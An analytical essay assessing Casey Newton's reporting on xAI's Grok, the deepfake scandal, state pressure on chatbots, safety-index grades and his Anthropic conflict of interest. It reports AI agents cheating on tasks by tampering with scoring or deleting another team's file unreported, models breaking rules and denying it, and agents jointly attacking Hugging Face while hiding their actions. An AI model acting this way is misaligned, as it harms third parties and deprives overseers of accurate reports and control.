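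This account partly supports Musk's explanation. Users did bait the chatbot, and a chatbot told to match the tone of a hateful thread will tend to write something hateful. But it was xAI that had told the chatbot to mirror people and hold their attention, which is close to what Newton had warned about that spring when he wrote about flattery.

The July posts also complicate the conclusion Newton drew in May. None of the three passages mentions Jews or Hitler. In May someone wanted Grok to discuss a particular political claim, and it did so far too often. In July, by xAI's account, the company told Grok to be blunt and engaging, and Grok praised Hitler. Newton worried that owners control their chatbots too well. If xAI's account is right, there is also reason to worry that owners can change a chatbot's behaviour without being able to predict the result. Thezvi was less willing to blame the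 July posts on clumsiness. He wrote that three times "is enemy action", counting July as the third incident of its kind, each worse than the last.

### Why Missouri didn't write to Musk

Newton and Roose opened an episode of Hard Fork, *X Hits Grok Bottom*, with the affair. Newton also brought it up in a Platformer column about free speech, *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*.

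Andrew Bailey, Missouri's attorney general, had threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with a claim of deceptive business practices. Their chatbots had allegedly put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey demanded a huge range of documents from the companies and described his campaign as a fight against censorship of the president.

Newton argued that a chatbot's opinion of a president is none of the government's business. He consulted two experts on the First Amendment, which protects speech from the government. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago told him that Bailey isn't entitled to use his power to enforce consumer protection law as a threat to change what chatbots say about Trump. In the relevant precedent, *NRA v. Vullo*, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in 2024 that a New York regulator had improperly pressed insurers to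 stop serving a gun-rights group. Bailey had taken the opposite side in Missouri's lawsuit against the federal government for pressing social networks to remove posts about COVID-19 and vaccines.

But Newton thought an unlawful demand could still work. Evelyn Douek of Stanford pointed out that the legal rule matters little if companies would rather appease politicians than fight them. Meta had stopped fact-checking political speech after politicians complained. None of the AI companies had publicly defended its right to free expression, and OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or didn't respond to Newton.

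Newton wrote at the end that if Bailey was really worried about chatbots and antisemitism, he might look at Grok, which was calling itself MechaHitler and advocating violence. Bailey had sent no letter to xAI, and Newton added, "I wonder why."

This is very strong evidence that Bailey was choosing his targets for political reasons, but it doesn't settle what should happen to xAI. The free-speech argument that protects ChatGPT's answers about Trump would also protect much of what Grok posted, so Newton can't consistently want Bailey to send Musk the same letter. The government can still decline to buy a chatbot, even if it may not punish the chatbot's opinions. A remark among that edition's links, "So, $200 million for MechaHitler?", points to this kind of pressure. The Defense Department had just awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

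### How the three promises held up

Grok's July posts were a fair test of what xAI had promised in May, and the results were mixed. Because xAI had published the prompts, outsiders could see that it had changed Grok's instructions, whereas in May they had only a theory until the company more or less confirmed it. They still needed xAI to say which instructions had caused the posts, because only xAI could run the full system with and without each line.

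The promised review did not prevent the posts. Either the faulty update went out without review, which would break the promise, or reviewers saw it and let it through, which may be more worrying. xAI didn't blame a rogue employee this time. A line such as "keep it engaging" looks harmless by itself, so to catch the problem, reviewers would have had to test the new instructions on the kind of hostile threads Grok replies to on X every day.

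xAI's monitoring is harder to judge. xAI says it noticed the bad responses on the morning of 8 July and started investigating immediately, so someone was monitoring Grok's output. But monitoring can only shorten an incident that has already begun, and screenshots of Grok's posts were spreading before xAI deleted them.

Newton's next xAI column was about a different product. Its subtitle in Platformer's archive says that AI companions are "arriving faster than platforms can build guardrails around them" and that parents should pay attention. He had raised the same concern about Meta's chatbots in April.

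### Sexualized images

Grok's next scandal did more direct harm, because the victims were real people. xAI had added image generation for X's premium subscribers in December 2024. Reports of sexualized deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) followed in mid-2025, and the problem grew sharply around Christmas, according to Dawn's *From guardrails to gaslighting*. People replied to women's photos on X and asked Grok to put the women in bikinis. Reuters counted 102 such public requests in ten minutes in early January, most of them aimed at young women. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Grok and Other ‘Nudification’ Apps Offered by Google and Apple* cites a figure of three million sexualized images in the 11 days after xAI released its image-editing feature.

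xAI's early response was close to none. Reporters who asked for comment got a brush-off, and some published Grok's own replies instead. Newton told User Mag's *Is anyone going to take accountability* that he had some sympathy for reporters who felt that "the only response we have is this Grok reply". The same article quotes the journalist Parker Molloy on what was wrong with this. A user had asked Grok for text about the incident and it generated something that looked like an apology, but nobody at xAI had apologized. Newton had applied the stricter rule himself in May, when he refused to treat Grok's account of its own prompt as evidence.

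Platformer followed the story through January. An edition led by *The project that turned me into a Claude Code believer*, about Newton's enthusiasm for Anthropic's programming tool, carried the headline "Who will stop Grok?" Newton then wrote a column on the scandal, *Grok gets blocked*, and said in its subtitle that a handful of foreign governments had "found the strength to do what Apple, Google, and the United States will not". Malaysia and Indonesia had just become the first countries to block the chatbot, Ng and Tarigan (2026) reported in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*.

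Newton asked who could stop a product when its maker wouldn't. Apple and Google were obvious candidates because they control the main app stores. Campaigners for women and children wanted both companies to remove Grok and X, and Democratic senators wrote to the chief executives of Apple and Google to demand stricter enforcement.

In April it emerged that Apple had done more about Grok than Newton could have known. According to MacDailyNews' *Apple threatened to remove xAI’s Grok from its App Store* (2026), Apple privately threatened to remove the app, rejected an update as inadequate and approved a later version only after xAI made further improvements. Apple's pressure seems to have had some effect, though Newton was still right that it hadn't removed the app. Because Apple kept its warning private, the women in the pictures and other app makers couldn't learn what standard it was enforcing.

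xAI did restrict the image tool in January, and the newsletter reported the climbdown under the headline "Grok caves", in the edition led by *Claude Code for writers*. The company has been less willing to accept limits set by law. In July 2026 it sued to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, the first in the United States, according to Ahmed (2026), in *The Deepfake Watchlist*.

### The merger and the Anthropic deal

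The structure of Musk's companies changed during these scandals. Platformer's archive lists two early 2026 headlines about the changes, ["Elon consolidates the X empire" and "Elon's space catapult"].

The mergers may also have weakened pressure from advertisers, one of the few pressures on Grok. Axios noted in July 2025 that when X was a separate company, its struggle to sell advertising made it harder to raise money. Once X was part of xAI, whose value depended on investors' hopes for AI, it mattered less if an advertiser left in disgust.

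In May 2026 Musk agreed to lease Colossus 1, one of his AI data centres, to Anthropic. Al Majalla's *From Claude to Colossus* cites reports that Anthropic will pay about $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic" that February, but according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), he later said he "was impressed" after meeting its senior leaders.

Newton argued in the subtitle of Platformer's *Did xAI just concede the AI race?* that Musk had plenty of reasons to make the deal, "but he wouldn’t have done it if he were ahead". The deal also benefited the employer of Newton's fiancé.

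Part of his claim is well supported. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Axios that Colossus 1 had ended up with capacity that "Grok's user base never grew into". This is evidence of weak demand for Grok, but a company can have a strong model that few people use. Musk replied that his company had already moved its training to a newer data centre, Colossus 2. If so, he could lease out the old one and keep competing. Google builds its own leading models and also sells computing power to Anthropic, so supplying a rival doesn't by itself mean that a company has stopped competing.

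Musk also attached a condition to the lease, reserving the right to take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk will decide what counts as harm. He also sees a new supply risk for Anthropic. A safety condition can be useful when its enforcer has clear criteria and no stake in the outcome, but Musk sells a competing chatbot, and his company brought Grok's image tool under control only after pressure from governments and Apple.

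## Is his comparison with rival companies fair?

Newton's most direct comparison comes near the end of Platformer's May 2025 column on Grok. He wrote that he didn't know why anyone would still trust it, but "my hopes are somewhat higher for some of its peers", which he didn't name. Two sentences later, he added that it was probably too late to give AI labs the benefit of the doubt.

His other comparisons are narrower. In 2024 he contrasted OpenAI with Meta only on whether a company can withdraw a dangerous model, and in 2025 he thought both were under the same pressure to flatter users. In his May 2026 column on xAI's place in the AI race, he discussed the strength of its business and models, not their safety.

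None of these columns ranks the companies on safety, and Newton makes only a modest claim about Grok. But a regular reader could conclude that Meta and xAI are careless while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are careful, so that impression needs testing too.

### Promises on paper

The same edition of Platformer linked to a TechCrunch report that xAI had missed its own deadline for a safety framework. The company had published a draft in February 2025 and said a final version would follow. Missing the deadline harmed nobody by itself, but xAI had just broken that promise when it asked people to believe three harder ones about Grok.

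Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Meta and xAI both have frameworks now, so the useful comparison is between their contents.

The most detailed outside review is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its reviewers found that xAI sets thresholds for dangerous abilities but has no procedure linking a breach to a decision about release. They also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They found that Meta had added detail on how it identifies risks but still needed measurable thresholds and a way to audit its safety framework. They considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company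 had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

The leading labs have similar gaps. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted another of the index's findings, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Some of them now make a pause conditional on what their competitors do. xAI isn't on that list, but perhaps only because it had promised less.

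The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 2026, doesn't clearly separate the companies either. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. Signing such a text commits a company to little, so not signing it is weak evidence of carelessness.

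### Outside grades

For the July 2026 index, seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. They worked from public documents, test results and a survey that the companies could answer. The institute averaged their grades on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. These are the overall results, with the two domains closest to Newton's concerns:

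| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The grades support what Newton wrote about Grok, and Meta's are well below those of the three leaders. Meta does worse on current harms than on its framework, which fits his complaints about its chatbots. But the leaders' grades are poor too. No company got better than a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced AI.

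The order is also not very stable. In the previous edition, from December 2025, xAI was fourth and Meta sixth. By July, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. Between the two editions, Grok had its image scandal and the institute added two indicators, one on how companies respond to major incidents and one on military uses of AI. Some of xAI's fall may therefore come from the new indicators.

Meta also answered the institute's survey, while xAI did not. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company took part, so xAI lost marks for not answering as well as for its conduct. That seems fair in an index partly about transparency, but it makes the F harder to interpret as a measure of danger.

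eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. They are also out of date in one important way. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so OpenAI's C takes no account of its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

### What the cheating tests measure

Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests the models themselves. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one cheated.

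In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) writes that cheating can mean tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

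xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures seem to support Newton's higher hopes for Grok's peers in the case of OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google.

Google's results show why one model can't represent a whole company. Its Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs, so the gap between it and Flash is wider than the gap between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Google would rank below xAI if judged by Flash but close to Anthropic if judged by Neon. Anthropic's models vary too, with Claude Opus 5 cheating in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%.

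With 25 scenarios, small differences also mean little. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so Gray Swan can't say with much confidence that Opus cheats more than Astra. But chance is unlikely to explain Grok's 50.9%.

The companies' ranking also depends on the danger being tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A low cheating rate would be little evidence about the problems Newton has covered at xAI and Meta, because an agent could follow every rule of a coding task and still post slurs, undress people in photographs or flirt with a child. Faisal's report doesn't give a score for any Meta model.

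Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it may have a conflict of interest of its own. It says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts.

The leading companies look worse in an earlier British test. The UK's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to read the full record of what models did during cybersecurity tasks. It counted a run as cheating if the model left the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule, and nobody had told the models to cheat. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All five cheated, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1% over 475 runs each, and most would not admit it when asked. The institute considers its figures lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases.

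The two sets of percentages aren't comparable because the tasks and models differ. But the British results suggest that Google and xAI aren't the only companies with a cheating problem.

### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Newton's own 2026 columns contain some of the best evidence against a simple divide between Meta and xAI and their rivals. At least three are about the Hugging Face attack. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) covers an investigation by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that more agents had taken part than outsiders had known. The agents had cooperated and tried to disguise their actions, and none had alerted a human.

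Newton told readers he had misunderstood the agents' motive in his earlier columns, and corrected the mistake. He quoted Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, who thought the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. He asked in the subtitle whether people should listen to an industry that was "begging for a slowdown".

Newton thought OpenAI's new safety measures were the least it could do, but he pointed out that nobody had required the company to publish so much detail. OpenAI looked worse because it let outsiders in, and another company could avoid looking bad by investigating privately. The lack of a similar report about Meta or xAI is therefore not good evidence that their agents behave better.

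Newton mentioned Anthropic's incidents in his September column about Jacob Coxon's resignation and noted that the company had hired METR to investigate them. He also quoted Senator Bernie Sanders on technology companies losing control of their creations and inserted his own verdict, "accurately".

The index's reviewers also criticized Anthropic, which received the best grade, for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school that killed many civilians.

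Meta and xAI don't make a natural pair either. In September 2026 Musk joined Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in calling for slower AI development. Zuckerberg did not (Yank-Jacobs, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*). Judged on public statements alone, xAI would belong with the leading labs and Meta would stand apart. But the index places Meta closer to the leaders than xAI, so what executives say about danger is a poor guide to what their companies do about it.

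### Who benefits from talk about safety?

Some critics think the leading labs' warnings mostly serve the labs. In September, Legum (2026) called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. That sacrifice is small, but it weakens Legum's claim.

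Mike Masnick argued more specifically on Techdirt in July 2026 that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open-weight models good, although the company said it didn't want a ban. Rules like that would hurt competitors who give away what Anthropic sells. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and it was the one major holdout from an open letter Nvidia had organized against restricting them, after OpenAI and Google signed late.

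*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) responds to the suspicion that AI companies warn about AI's dangers to advertise their products' power, distract people from present harms or secure rules that shut out smaller competitors. Alexander replies that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. He adds that many of the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

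Alexander gives good evidence that the fear is sincere. That doesn't refute Masnick's argument, because an executive can sincerely fear AI and still prefer the safety rules that suit his company. Newton's view of the labs as flawed messengers with a serious warning is consistent with both sincere fear and self-interest.

### The Anthropic relationship

Masnick's charge is awkward for Newton because Newton's own worry about open weights is in line with the interests of Anthropic, where his fiancé works. Newton's AI columns open with a disclosure, which in 2026 usually reads "This is a column about AI. My fiancé works at Anthropic." He put a version of it above his farewell to Hard Fork because that column mentioned AI.

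Newton describes his connection to Anthropic in Platformer's *Ethics policy*. His partner became a software engineer there in January 2025. His partner found the job independently of Newton, and Anthropic didn't know about the relationship when he applied. He doesn't act as a source or pass on confidential information, and he doesn't work on the product and policy questions that Newton mainly covers. The couple live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate. They got engaged in February 2026.

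Newton owns no individual stocks, and companies that Platformer covers can't advertise in it. He promises to link to his disclosure in any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry, even if Anthropic isn't mentioned. He also asks readers how he could improve the disclosure.

This disclosure is unusually full, but Newton doesn't say in the policy whether his fiancé holds Anthropic shares. Technology companies often include shares in engineers' pay. By his own account, Anthropic was worth $965 billion in September 2026 and was heading for what could be the largest stock market debut ever. If his fiancé does own shares, he has a direct financial interest in how the public sees the company. Disclosing that conflict doesn't remove it, and to avoid it entirely Newton would have to stop writing about AI, which is now most of his work.

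The timing is evidence against the idea that Newton's relationship produced his views. He raised his doubts about Llama in July 2024, six months before his partner started at Anthropic. The best-known complaints that he is too friendly to the industry, from Marcus and Karpf, also predate the job.

His treatment of Anthropic since then has been mixed. He criticized its unannounced changes to Claude in the same column where he condemned Grok. In September 2026, as the company was preparing to go public, he prominently covered Coxon's accusation and Evan Hubinger's support for it. A writer trying to protect Anthropic would have had good reason to leave both out.

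But that column covers Anthropic's own security incidents in a sentence or two, while OpenAI's attack got several columns. OpenAI's case was much better documented, with a 91-page report, so the difference may be ordinary news judgement. Newton has also written enthusiastically about Claude Code. He admits that Coxon's post made little impression on him at first, which he says "tells you something about the bubble I inhabit". Living among people who take catastrophe for granted could affect what he finds newsworthy, even if he never tries to favour Anthropic.

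The conflict matters most when he compares Anthropic with OpenAI, its biggest competitor. It matters less for his verdict on Grok, which readers can check against xAI's own admissions and work by people unconnected to him. Anthropic's interests also conflict less with Musk's than they did in 2025, because it now rents computing power from his company. Ben Pouladian, a technology researcher quoted by Axios, attributed the deal to Anthropic and Musk's shared rivalry with Altman.
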